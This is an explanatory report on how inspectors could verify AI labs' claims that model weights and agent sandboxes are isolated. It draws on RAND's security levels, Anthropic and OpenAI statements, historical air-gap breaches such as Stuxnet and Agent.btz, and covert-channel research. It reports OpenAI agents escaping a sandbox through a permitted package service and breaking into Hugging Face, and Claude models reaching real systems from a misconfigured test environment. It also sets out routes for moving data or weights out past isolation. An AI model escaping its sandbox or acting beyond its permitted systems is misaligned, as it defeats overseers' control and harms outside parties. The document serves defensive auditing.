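# Can inspectors verify that an AI lab's systems are isolated as claimed?

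## What a claim of isolation says and what would make it true

An isolation claim is a company's statement that data or software inside a named boundary cannot reach the outside, and that nobody outside can reach in. The companies that build the most capable AI models make such claims about the models themselves, because a thief could copy them, and about the AI agents they train and test, because an agent could act on computers beyond the test. Governments, customers and the public rely on these claims but can see almost nothing of the systems they describe. To confirm a claim, an inspector would first need to establish exactly what the company meant, because a phrase such as "no internet access" covers many separate facts about cables, settings, software and people.

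A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, so whoever copies them has the model. RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, explained why it singled them out for protection. Training had reportedly cost 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while a thief who held the weights would need only the computing power to run them and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The thief could then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Nobody can recall a leaked copy, and RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked.

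A model becomes an agent when software lets it take actions such as running programs, editing files and sending requests to other computers. Companies confine those actions to a sandbox, a restricted computing environment. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions. A virtual computer is software that behaves like a separate machine but shares physical hardware with others. For its security tests of July 2026, OpenAI defined the sandbox as separate from both its internal infrastructure and the public internet. Its models still got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

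### Air gaps and logical isolation

An air gap is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a system and the outside. People who need to move data across it carry a disk or USB stick by hand, or install a data diode, a hardware device that lets data pass in only one direction. Logical isolation uses settings and software to separate a system that remains physically connected. For example, a cable may run from the protected machine towards the internet, with a rule on a device along the way that discards the traffic. An inspector checks an air gap by looking for stray cables or radios, but has to judge the rules when checking logical isolation, since cables are expected there. An administrator can change those rules in seconds and change them back.

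Many sandboxes allow a little outbound traffic, or egress, which is data leaving a system or network. Agents that write software need packages, which are ready-made components for building larger programs, so a company may let the sandbox contact a permitted service that supplies them. At OpenAI this service was Artifactory, a third-party package manager that OpenAI hosted internally.

Weights in commercial use cannot be air-gapped. Customers expect a model to answer online at any hour, as RAND pointed out, and the machines that answer them have to hold the weights. In February 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 through its own service and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a claim about where those weights can go has to cover equipment that several companies run. Such a model can have strong or weak logical isolation, but only copies that serve no outside customer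 can be air-gapped.

### Weights that stay in and agents that stay in

Companies often promise "our weights cannot leave" and "our agents cannot act outside" in one sentence, but the two claims concern different machines. The model usually runs on a cluster of computers that holds the weights, and it sends commands to a sandbox that holds none. An agent can therefore break out of its sandbox and attack someone else's server without the weights leaving the cluster, and a thief with an employee's credentials can copy the weights without entering a sandbox.

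Stealing a model's weights also requires sending out far more data than misusing somebody else's server does. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, fill terabytes of storage. If a cluster can send out no more than one megabyte per second, a single terabyte takes between eleven and twelve days to leave, which gives a monitor time to notice. The commands an agent uses to misuse a server might fill only a few kilobytes, which would get out in a fraction of a second under the same limit. A bandwidth cap is therefore decent evidence about weight theft but almost no evidence about agents. Even for weights, the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about such caps. Some thought them an extremely useful defence, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

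Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separately lists the theft of weights, the risk of the company's own models hacking their way out of its systems, and the risk of someone outside turning its models or others against those systems. These dangers overlap when an escaped agent gains administrator rights on machines near the weights, because the boundary around the weights then faces an intruder that started on the inside. OpenAI responded to the July escape with promises about both the boundary around its weights and the one around its agents.

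### What Anthropic and OpenAI claimed in 2026

In a statement dated 31 August, Anthropic reported the results of a security campaign that began in April and brought in about 150 product engineers. It had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and had reduced the number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Standing access is permission that an account holds at all times, whether or not a task needs it. Blocking traffic by default leaves room for exceptions, and Anthropic gave neither their number nor their destinations. Nor can an outsider tell from a reduction in accounts how many still have standing access.

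Anthropic set a stricter rule for partners who test its models' hacking abilities. They must use a sandbox without internet access, whose only outside connection is to the interface of the model under test, and check that configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic also asked partners to state the boundary to the model as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a fact ("You do not have internet access"). This request drew on an incident it reported in July, in which Claude models reached real systems from a partner's test environment that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Testers had told the models they had no internet access, and the company suspects that this false claim led them to doubt that the systems they saw were real.

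The kind of claim OpenAI made changed over the same months. In July, OpenAI (2026) described its test environment as "highly isolated". On 18 August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had designed new controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. This describes the controls' design, so an inspector would still want the test results. Eight days later, OpenAI promised more isolated sandboxes and tighter control over access to weights.

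By 23 October, OpenAI had described offline environments for training and evaluation in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, and had set its strongest models to attack the boundaries. The company lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet among the models' findings.

The latest statement, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November, presents sandboxes as one safeguard among several, including monitoring. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training takes place without an internet connection, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and research jobs stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the July escape had shown that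 isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. A lab that promises to detect and stop an escape accepts that one may happen. That promise is easier to check than a promise that no escape will occur, because an inspector can trigger the mechanism under safe conditions and time it.

### Isolated against whom

No boundary stops every attacker, so a claim that model weights are isolated means little unless the lab specifies which attackers it covers. RAND developed the scale commonly used for this. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 current staff of frontier AI companies and six government information security specialists. They catalogued 38 ways to steal weights, sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each level should stop.

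| Level | Attackers it should stop | Handling of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Internal storage, access controls, an access log |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Storage on servers only, encryption, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Central storage on dedicated devices; access through software that hinders copying |
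| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |

RAND defines the highest level more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet attainable and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels but disagreed about the two highest. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others that no system would seriously hinder a leading state. Some wanted to limit authorised access to the weights to a number of people in the low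 tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. RAND also warned that its lists of measures were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so an inspector cannot certify a level by checking that each listed measure is in place.

RAND meant the levels to fit the labs' safety frameworks, the published policies that tie a company's safeguards to its models' capabilities. Those policies already tended to grade protection by type of attacker, but RAND thought they lacked concrete security plans. The levels still fit the frameworks only loosely, and Anthropic, for example, grades its safeguards on its own scale of AI Safety Levels. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic aimed the ASL-3 protections for model weights at cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with comparable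 means, and "sophisticated insiders".

The last exclusion, of sophisticated insiders, is wider than its name suggests. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. Its claim covers much the same outside criminals as RAND's SL3 but excludes the people best placed to take the weights. SL3 expressly includes disgruntled employees.

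OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the controls used to protect unreleased weights: encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person, and detailed logs. The company aligns its wider security programme with ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and supports it with SOC 2 evaluations, in which outside auditors report on a firm's controls. Assigning a RAND level to these controls requires a judgement about which attackers they would defeat.

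According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page second Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop sophisticated insiders or nation-state attackers with novel methods. Anthropic listed ten controls on weights, such as limiting outbound bandwidth and requiring a second person to approve access, and it redacted the caveats on six of them without identifying which six. A lab has good reason to keep its weak points from thieves, but the redactions mean that any of the ten may have a known gap, and only someone with the unredacted text can tell.

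### "No internet access", taken apart

The claim about agents is shorter, for example "this sandbox has no internet access". An inspector can still break it into separate statements, each of which a single finding could refute.

| Part of the claim | Statement to check | A finding that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Cables | Every physical route from the sandbox's host machines to the internet appears on the network plan and passes through a device that blocks it | One live cable missing from the plan |
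| Wireless | The host machines contain no working Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or mobile-network equipment | One active radio |
| Settings | The blocking devices discard all outbound traffic except to listed destinations, and the virtual computer cannot reach its host or its neighbours | One rule that admits an unlisted destination |
| Permitted services | The list of services is complete, and none of them can pass a request onward to the internet | One service that relays a request |
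| People | No account can alter the rules or move data across without a second person's approval and a record | One unlisted account with that power |
| Time | Every statement above held throughout every run, including restarts and repairs | One hour with a rule switched off |

The row on cables rarely settles whether a sandbox in the cloud is isolated. The machines have a physical route to the internet because customers and engineers use the same data centres, so isolation depends on settings and software, including the software that keeps virtual computers apart on shared hardware. Anthropic has been using its unreleased models to find and repair weaknesses in that software by attacking it.

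A short claim of isolation most easily leaves out the services that the sandbox is permitted to contact. OpenAI accurately stated that its July environment gave the models no direct internet access, but the sandbox could contact Artifactory, which could contact the internet to fetch packages. If a sandbox can send requests to a service that can send requests to the internet, the sandbox may be able to reach the internet through that service. An inspector who checked only the sandbox's own connections would have found nothing wrong. Inspectors have to verify whole paths, following each permitted service to everything it can contact in turn.

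After the incident, The Stack quoted a critic named Keirstead, who asked why the environment had allowed any outbound traffic. He thought the agent should have sent its requests to people or agents outside, who would then put the packages in a location it could read but not write to. He added that high-security tests commonly put a hardware data diode in front of the sandbox. A diode that points inward lets packages in but lets nothing out by that route. This arrangement is slower because somebody has to handle each request, but it would spare an inspector most of the work of checking permitted services. OpenAI did not answer The Stack's questions about its sandboxing strategy.

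The row on time matters because an inspection can only show whether a system was isolated during the visit. Companies run some evaluations thousands of times on virtual computers that exist for minutes, and each new computer starts from a configuration file that someone may have edited since the last one. Anthropic's rule of checking before every evaluation reduces the time between checks to the length of one evaluation, if the checks leave records an outsider can trust.

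### Why one open path outweighs any number of closed ones

Each statement in the table is a broad negative, which is easier to refute than to prove. The company claims that every path by which data could cross the boundary is closed. An inspector can refute this by finding one open path, but proving it requires a complete list of paths and a reliable test of each, and nobody can supply the complete list. RAND assumed that some methods of attack are still unknown to security experts, and noted that most operations by advanced attackers persist for years before anyone discovers them. Claims about weights are hard to prove for the same reason, since one forgotten copy on a less protected machine defeats the purpose of securing all the others.

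Testing can miss weaknesses in a sandbox. OpenAI wrote that it had "tested and validated" its sandbox before the July incident, but the agents then combined previously unknown vulnerabilities in the permitted service. The earlier tests may have been careful, but they covered the paths that the testers could think of.

An inspection can only reduce doubt about the kinds of open path it tests for. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an open path before any inspection is 30 per cent, and that in half of those cases the path is of a kind not on the checklist. An inspector tests for every listed kind without error and finds nothing. That leaves a 15 in 85 chance of an open path, or about 18 per cent, because the 15 cases in 100 with a listed kind of path have been ruled out. Repeating the same tests cannot lower the figure, since all the remaining doubt concerns paths that are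 not on the checklist. Finding a single open path would have raised it to 100 per cent. Auditors can state the remaining doubt as an assurance level, a grade for how much confidence a conclusion deserves.

A company can make its claim easier to confirm by shrinking P. Blocking outbound traffic by default does this in part, because the inspector can concentrate on the listed exceptions and the device that enforces the rule instead of having to think of every destination. The claim then depends on that device, which is why RAND, from SL4 upward, wanted critical protections in specialised hardware and an exposed surface small enough for people to review comprehensively, often by hand. Removing the connection altogether shrinks P further than any rule can, but an air-gapped network still needs software updates, repairs and a way to get its results out, and the people and storage devices that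 provide them remain in P.

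## Isolated networks reached by USB drive, contractor or overlooked connection

Intruders have crossed air gaps many times, and in the documented cases they mostly used traffic that the owners needed for their work. An employee moved files on a USB drive, a contractor brought in a laptop, or somebody had joined two networks for convenience. An inspector who knew nothing about the attack could often have found the route beforehand by asking who and what crossed the boundary.

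### How Stuxnet reached Natanz

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. It targeted Natanz, an Iranian plant that enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges at very high speed. The worm altered what the centrifuges' controllers, the small industrial computers that run them, did.

Outsiders have had to infer how isolated the plant was. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) noted in *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*, an analysis for the security company Symantec, that engineers often program such controllers from Windows computers with no connection to the internet or even to the site's internal network. The worm was suited to such a target because it carried all its sabotage instructions and could work where its makers could not reach it.

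Symantec's analysts suggested, in a scenario they labelled speculation, that a contractor, knowingly or not, or an insider had brought the worm in, perhaps on a removable drive. They had firmer evidence about where the worm started, because each copy kept a dated list of the computers it had passed through. From 3,280 copies, they traced about 12,000 infections to ten first infections between June 2009 and May 2010 at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. At one organisation, somebody had put the same USB drive into three computers. The analysts warned that they had recovered only a small share of all copies and that some computers' clocks may have been wrong. Langner (2011), a German specialist in industrial control systems, found the analysis plausible but could not check it without Symantec's data.

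In *More on Stuxnet*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2013) quoted Langner's argument that the attackers bypassed the plant's defences by infecting contractors, whose security was weaker. The contractors eventually brought their mobile devices and USB sticks to the site and connected them there.

An earlier version of the worm may have relied more on a person to carry it into the plant. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) compares a 2007 version with later ones and concludes that the attackers added ways of spreading because they had lost physical contact with a trusted carrier. Press reports describe such a carrier but disagree about who it was. In *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran*, Zetter and Modderkolk (2019) reported from intelligence sources that the Dutch intelligence service had recruited an Iranian engineer, who entered Natanz posing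 as a mechanic for a front company. According to SC Media's summary of their account, *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant Stuxnet*, he either used a USB drive himself or infected the system of an engineer at the plant.

In January 2024, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant gave a different account. It identified the carrier as a Dutch engineer working in Dubai, who installed equipment containing the malware in 2007 (Aksunger, 2024, *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran*). The security news site SystemTek (2024) described the equipment as a water pump and added that the engineer may not have understood what he was doing. Neither the United States nor Israel has openly admitted responsibility for Stuxnet, so both versions remain press accounts.

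These routes would have appeared in different records. A register of every laptop and storage device that entered the plant would have shown contractors' equipment routinely crossing the air gap, but it would have missed malware inside a pump. To investigate that route, an inspector would have needed the delivery list, and would have had to ask which new equipment contained electronics and who had handled it on the way. Neither record would have identified the worm, but either could have disproved a claim that nothing from outside ever touched the control network.

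The worm went unnoticed for at least a year. Symantec's earliest copy dates from June 2009, and VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, reported the worm on 17 June 2010. According to Langner, an unidentified person had already submitted the early version in 2007 to VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files for antivirus companies to examine, but no company understood it at the time.

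By the end of September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. Langner thought the worm had spread through trusted connections between contractors, their other customers and their own offices. He rejected a popular explanation, that a programming error let it escape from Natanz on an engineer's laptop, because the infected controllers held only the worm's sabotage code, which could not infect a laptop. If he is right, an inspector at Natanz would also have needed to know which other networks the contractors' machines connected to.

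### What nuclear inspectors could see

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, visited Natanz throughout and counted centrifuges. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the IAEA's quarterly figures rose steadily to a peak of 8,692 installed machines in November 2009, and that the IAEA report of 18 February 2010 was the first to show problems.

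In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) worked out from such reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, or 11 to 12 per cent of the peak number, in late 2009 or early 2010. They inferred that the machines had broken and wrote that Stuxnet could have been the cause. According to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), by February 2011 the same analysts believed that the worm had destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges but had not stopped Iran from adding to its stockpile of enriched uranium.

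Langner was more cautious about the damage. Nobody outside Iran knew how many controllers the worm had infected, and the problems the IAEA reported could in theory have had another cause. Iran's centrifuges followed an obsolete design that broke constantly, so the plant kept thousands of spares and ran a protection system that shut off failed machines while the rest kept spinning. Press photographs from 2008 show a control-room screen with two centrifuges shut off. A rise in failures was weak evidence of sabotage because poor manufacturing or rough handling could also have caused it.

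The inspectors' reports did not establish the cause even after the worm became public. In November 2010 the IAEA recorded a halt in enrichment at Natanz, and Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, could only ask whether Stuxnet had caused it. Van Dine (2017), in a paper on nuclear security, wrote that it became clear only over time that the failures were not ordinary mechanical ones. Software analysts found the cause, and Zetter, in *Countdown to Zero Day*, recounts that the trail began with a handful of malicious files on one computer.

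Even a visitor allowed to examine the controllers might not have found the worm's changes, because the worm hid them from anyone who looked through the plant's own engineering software. Symantec's analysts warned that victims who checked would see nothing wrong. An inspector who relies on a system's own display is therefore trusting the system under inspection.

Langner described evidence that did not depend on the display. The later attack slowed whole groups of centrifuges almost to a stop and sped them up again, which experienced staff could have heard if they had taken off their ear protection. If the plant used the supervisory software that the worm also infected, an independent recording of network traffic would have shown unusual messages going to the controllers. A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told him that the team had done no testing of its own in 2010 and was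 following the findings published abroad.

The IAEA inspectors' counts were good enough to show that something had changed, but the inspectors were not there to find malware. An auditor at an AI lab would be in a similar position if they could see that a cluster was drawing power and running jobs but could not tell whether anybody had copied the weights. Weight theft is harder to notice than sabotage because the original file still works after it is copied.

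### Agent.btz on US military networks

In 2008 someone at a US military base in the Middle East plugged an infected USB drive into a laptop attached to US Central Command's network. The worm on the drive, Agent.btz, spread undetected to both classified and unclassified military systems, and the Pentagon took nearly 14 months to remove it. Officials called the incident the worst breach of US military computers in history, and the response led to the creation of US Cyber Command.

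The Agent.btz worm copied itself onto USB drives, so people who used the same drives on classified and unclassified machines would have carried it from one to the other, even if the networks were not connected. The worm could also search a computer for data and send it to a distant server. That function was useless by itself on a machine with no internet connection, so a thief would have needed another drive or an unnoticed connection to get the data out.

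Observers disagreed about who made the worm. Some doubted that it was designed for military networks, while two US agencies in 2016 listed it among the work of Russian intelligence services. Its origin hardly matters for isolation, because a stray criminal worm could have taken the same route. A lab that tells an inspector which attackers it defends against cannot assume that malware carried in on a drive will come only from those attackers.

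An inspector could have found this route in a short visit. Windows computers normally keep a history of the drives connected to them, and finding the same drive in the histories of a classified and an unclassified machine would have shown that data could cross between them. Interviews would also have worked, since staff who move files between two networks every day can usually say how they do it. The Pentagon's remedy addressed the same weakness by banning USB drives and switching off the Windows feature that started programs from them automatically.

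The cleaning took so long partly because people carry drives between computers. A technician can disinfect a computer, and a drive from somebody's desk can infect it again the next day. After such a breach, a claim that the network is isolated again depends on a complete list of the drives and machines. An inspector should ask a lab whether it could produce such a list today.

### What surveys of air-gap attacks found

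ESET (2021), a Slovak security company, compared every publicly known set of malware tools built to attack air-gapped networks and counted 17. All 17 used USB drives to move data across the gap. ESET found no confirmed case of attackers using a covert channel such as sound or radio, although there had been alleged sightings. It recommended that defenders deal with USB drives before more exotic methods that researchers had demonstrated but no publicly disclosed attack had used.

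ESET's result is strong evidence of what attackers have done but weaker evidence of what they could do. ESET had no samples of three of the 17 toolsets, which it knew only from leaked documents, and it could count only attacks that somebody had discovered. Security companies learn of new malware mainly from reports their products send back. Computers on air-gapped networks send none, so ESET described these networks as a significant blind spot. Several of the toolsets had been active for many years before anyone exposed them.

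ESET's definition also excludes intrusions through an overlooked connection, such as a forgotten cable, because it counts only toolsets that carried information between an isolated system and the attacker by some offline means. The finding that all 17 used USB drives therefore describes attacks on networks that really were disconnected, and cannot show how often a supposedly disconnected network has a live connection.

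Most of the 17 worked without an accomplice. The attackers first infected an ordinary computer with internet access, often by email, and waited for an employee to carry a drive from it to the isolated network. In rarer cases, the evidence pointed to an accomplice on site who prepared the drive and ran the malware. Background checks on staff help guard against accomplices but do little about an employee who doesn't know the drive is infected.

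About half of the toolsets could only take data out, while the others could also bring new commands in. At an AI lab, the first kind would be used to steal model weights. A data diode that only lets data into the network would not stop this theft, because the stolen data leaves on a drive.

Isolation can also make machines easier to attack. In the ten years before the review, Microsoft had repaired more than ten critical flaws of one kind that attackers exploit through USB drives. A connected computer can receive such repairs within days, but an isolated one gets them only when somebody carries them in. ESET said that an air gap does nothing to protect outdated systems or correct "poor employee habits". If the update log shows frequent updates, an inspector should ask how each one crossed the gap. If it shows none for a year, the machines probably contain flaws that attackers already know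 about.

Newer cases have followed the same pattern. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes an espionage group that attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus from at least August 2019, and a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024. At the embassy, the group relied on employees using the same USB drive on an internet-connected computer and an isolated one. The drive carried information about the isolated machine to the connected one, and new programs back to the isolated machine.

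ESET first publicly described the embassy attack in October 2024, more than five years after it began. The company never traced how the group got into the first connected computer, and never saw the component that must have copied files from the isolated machine onto the drive. It inferred that this component existed from another tool, which collected those files on the connected side. The use of USB drives is well supported, but the amount of material that left the embassy is unknown.

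The embassy, like the Pentagon, could have exposed this route by comparing the drives used on its isolated computers with those used in its offices. The comparison would be simpler if the isolated computers accepted only a few numbered drives and staff were allowed to connect those drives to only one other machine, a designated transfer computer. An inspector could then identify any other drive in the connection history as a violation without judging whether it carried malware.

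### Connections that should not have been there

ESET's review could not count networks that had never been properly separated, but US government inspectors had found many. Sean McGurk, who directed the cybersecurity centre of the US Department of Homeland Security, told Congress in May 2011 that his teams had carried out hundreds of assessments at private companies, including operators of industrial equipment (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Cybersecurity*, 2011). He said they had never found the network that ran the equipment separate from the company's office network. They found an average of 11 direct connections between the two, and as many as 250 in extreme cases.

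McGurk did not report what the owners believed, although people often cite his testimony as proof that they wrongly thought their networks were isolated. Some must have known about at least some of the connections, since managers want production figures in their offices and suppliers want to service machines remotely. But a company with 250 connections is unlikely to have had an accurate list of them. The connections he described also led to office networks, not directly to the internet. An intruder would have had to get into the office network first and then cross over from there, much as OpenAI's agents went through the package service in July 2026.

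The companies had also volunteered for the assessments, some because they had already suffered an intrusion, so they were not a random sample. Companies with careful separation may have seen less need for the department's help. Even so, hundreds of assessments found no separated networks, which suggests that separation on paper was a poor guide to actual practice, at least in American industry at that time.

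It is easier to refute a claim of separation than to make it true. Suppose a network has 11 connections and an inspector has a 90 per cent chance of spotting each one, independently of the others. The inspector will almost certainly find at least one, which is enough to refute the claim, but the chance of finding all 11 is only about 31 per cent (0.9^11). If the owner removes every connection the inspector found and announces that the network is now separate, the new claim is probably false.

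At these companies, comparing the network plan with the equipment itself would have revealed any connections the plan left out. An inspector could also have asked for the maintenance contracts. A supplier that promises to diagnose a fault remotely within an hour needs a connection, and if the plan shows none, either the contract or the plan is wrong.

### Drives and repair visits at an AI lab

A disconnected AI cluster would have more of these crossings than an embassy does. Large clusters contain many thousands of parts, and some fail every week, so technicians regularly carry replacement disks, laptops and test equipment in and out. A network isolated to RAND's SL5 would also depend on such visits for everything it could no longer do over an outside connection.

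Drives also remove the protection that model weights get from their large size. A pocket-sized drive that writes 500 megabytes per second can copy a terabyte in about 33 minutes, while a connection capped at one megabyte per second would need at least eleven days. A lab that shows an inspector its bandwidth cap should therefore also show which machines near the weights accept a drive and who can reach them.

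The most useful records are the ones an inspector can check against a document from outside the lab, because an employee who leaves a visit out of the lab's register usually has no control over the supplier's invoice.

| What crosses the boundary | What the lab should record | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Software carried in on a drive | The drive's serial number, the files on it and the computers it was used on before | The supplier's published list of files |
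| Results or weights carried out | Who approved the transfer and how much data it contained | The recipient's receipt, showing the same amount |
| A technician's visit | Names, times, devices brought in and machines opened | The supplier's invoice and the building's entry log |
| A failed disk leaving for repair or disposal | Its serial number and proof that staff erased or destroyed it | The manufacturer's or recycler's receipt |
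| New equipment | Every storage device and radio inside it, and who handled it in transit | The manufacturer's parts list and the shipping documents |
| A connection for remote maintenance | Its place on the network plan, the reason for it and the date it ends | The maintenance contract |

An inspector can check a random sample of suppliers' invoices against the lab's register of visits, rather than checking every one. Suppose that the invoices show 1,000 visits in a year and that ten of them are missing from the register. An inspector who picks 100 invoices has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one missing visit, and picking 300 raises the chance to about 97 per cent. Even one missing visit would disprove a claim that the lab records every crossing, though it would not prove that anyone took anything.

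Even when the records match, an inspector can miss two things. A contractor's laptop can be correctly listed in the register and still carry malware that neither the contractor nor the lab knows about, as probably happened at Natanz. A drive hidden in someone's pocket won't appear in the invoices or the register, so the inspector also has to check whether the machines would accept it.

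## Leaks by sound, radio waves and light

Radio waves, sound and light can carry data across an air gap without anyone having to move a drive. Every working computer gives off some of them, and an eavesdropper who is close enough can sometimes recover data from them. Malware can also make a computer give off signals on purpose. A route like this, which nobody designed to carry information, is called a covert channel. Most covert channels are far too slow to carry a model's weights, but almost all could carry the key that decrypts the weights.

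### Why a disconnected computer still gives off signals

Computers represent data by switching electric currents on and off. Kuhn (2006) explained in *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* that each switch sends out a brief electromagnetic pulse. Cables and circuit boards therefore act as weak, accidental aerials, and the pattern of the pulses depends on the data. Fans and disks also make noise, busy chips grow hotter and draw more current, and screens and indicator lights give off light. An outsider may learn something about the computer's work from anything that changes with it.

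An air gap removes only the connections installed to carry data. The computer still needs mains power, and radio waves pass through ordinary walls. According to *TEMPEST*, a declassified history by the US National Security Agency, leaked signals can travel half a mile or more through the air in some cases, and a mile or more along power lines, telephone lines or water pipes.

An eavesdropper can pick up a computer's normal emissions without access to the machine, but gets only the information those emissions happen to carry. An attacker using a covert channel can choose what to send, but must first get malware onto the machine, for example on a USB drive. Keeping out all malware therefore prevents covert channels but not eavesdropping.

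### Cipher machines, displays and TEMPEST

In 1943 a researcher at Bell's laboratory was testing a cipher machine that the company had sold to the US military as secure. Each time the machine advanced, a spike appeared on an instrument in a distant part of the laboratory, and he found he could read the secret message from the spikes. The army's Signal Corps doubted this would work outside a laboratory and asked for proof. Bell's engineers listened for about an hour from a building in New York about 80 feet (24 metres) from an army cipher centre. Within about four hours of finishing, they had worked out three quarters of the text.

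As remedies, Bell proposed shielding the machine, filtering the signals on its wires, and masking them with other signals. The army rejected the shielded machine because it overheated and was hard to maintain, and instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across. After the war people forgot the problem, but in 1951 the CIA rediscovered it on the same type of machine, reading messages about a quarter of a mile down the signal line. The NSA later gave the problem the cover name TEMPEST, which now also refers to the standards for protecting against it.

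The rule that followed in 1951 required either a controlled zone of 200 feet in every direction, at least ten machines running at once, or a waiver. NSA admits in its history that the distance was "quite arbitrary". It was the largest zone officials thought most stations could maintain, and nobody had shown that interception was impossible beyond it. An inspector who finds a safety distance in a lab's rules should ask whether it is based on measurements of how far away signals can be intercepted.

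The public learned of the problem in 1985 from Wim van Eck, an engineer at the Dutch post and telephone company. His paper *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* reported that cheap, widely available equipment could pick up a clear picture of a display's contents from about 50 metres away, or about 10 metres if the display had a metal case. He estimated maximum ranges of about 1 kilometre without a metal case and 200 metres with one. In February 1985 he repeated the experiment in broad daylight from a van in London for a BBC programme, and none of the many onlookers asked what the team was doing.

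None of van Eck's displays exceeded the limits then proposed for radio interference. Those limits protect radio and television reception, and a signal too weak to disturb a neighbour's television can still carry readable text. An inspector therefore learns very little about the risk of eavesdropping from evidence that a lab's servers meet ordinary interference rules.

Flat screens can leak text too. Kuhn picked up text from a notebook computer 10 metres away, through three plasterboard walls, in a building with well over a hundred other computers. Placing a machine among many others does not reliably hide its signals. Van Eck found that filling a room with terminals was no real solution, and Kuhn explained that an eavesdropper can separate the signals of two identical computers side by side.

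Displays are unusually easy targets, though, because they repeat the same picture 60 to 85 times a second. The servers that hold model weights rarely show anything on a screen, and people don't view a terabyte of weights on one. Kuhn cites an experiment closer to an AI lab's situation, in which researchers extracted secret cryptographic values from a component inside a server by radio from 5 metres away.

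### Malware that turns a computer into a transmitter

*On Covert Acoustical Mesh Networks in Air* (Hanspach and Goetz, 2014) describes a system in which infected computers up to about 20 metres apart exchanged data by sound too high for people to hear. Each computer could pass messages on to the next, which extended the range, and the researchers proposed sending out a victim's keystrokes this way. They noted that most security measures ignore sound.

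Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel has since published the longest series of such demonstrations. The group has sent data out through radio waves from video cables, heat from processors, and the noise of fans and hard disks. *ODINI* used magnetic fields, *xLED* (2017) used the lights on a network router, and *RAMBO* used radio waves from a computer's memory. In *SmartAttack* (2025), the receiver is a smartwatch. *COVID-bit* (2022) describes the sequence these attacks share. The attacker breaches the air gap, spreads through the network, gathers data, and only then needs a way to send it out.

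Signals can also travel inward. *Talking to the Airgap* (2025) showed that some small devices with no radio parts can still pick up radio commands if the attacker's code is already running on them. An attacker might use this to control malware without getting a second drive into the building.

The table groups the published results by carrier. Most of the rates come from a comparison in *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026), and most of the distances come from *VisiSploit* (2016) and *DiskFiltration* (2016). The distance and rate in a row often come from different experiments, so no single experiment has necessarily achieved both.

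| Carrier | Distance | Data rate | What had to be true beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from a display in normal use | About 50 m, or 10 m with a metal case | Whatever the screen shows | Readable text on the screen and a receiver in range; no malware |
| Heat | Neighbouring computers | 1 to 8 bits per hour | Malware on both computers |
| USB power | A phone plugged into the computer, a direct view of an attached device, or contact with the cable | 0.2 to 1 bit per second | Malware with administrator rights, and someone or something to observe the signal |
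| Magnetic field | A phone close by | Up to 5 bits per second | Malware inside and a phone under the attacker's control |
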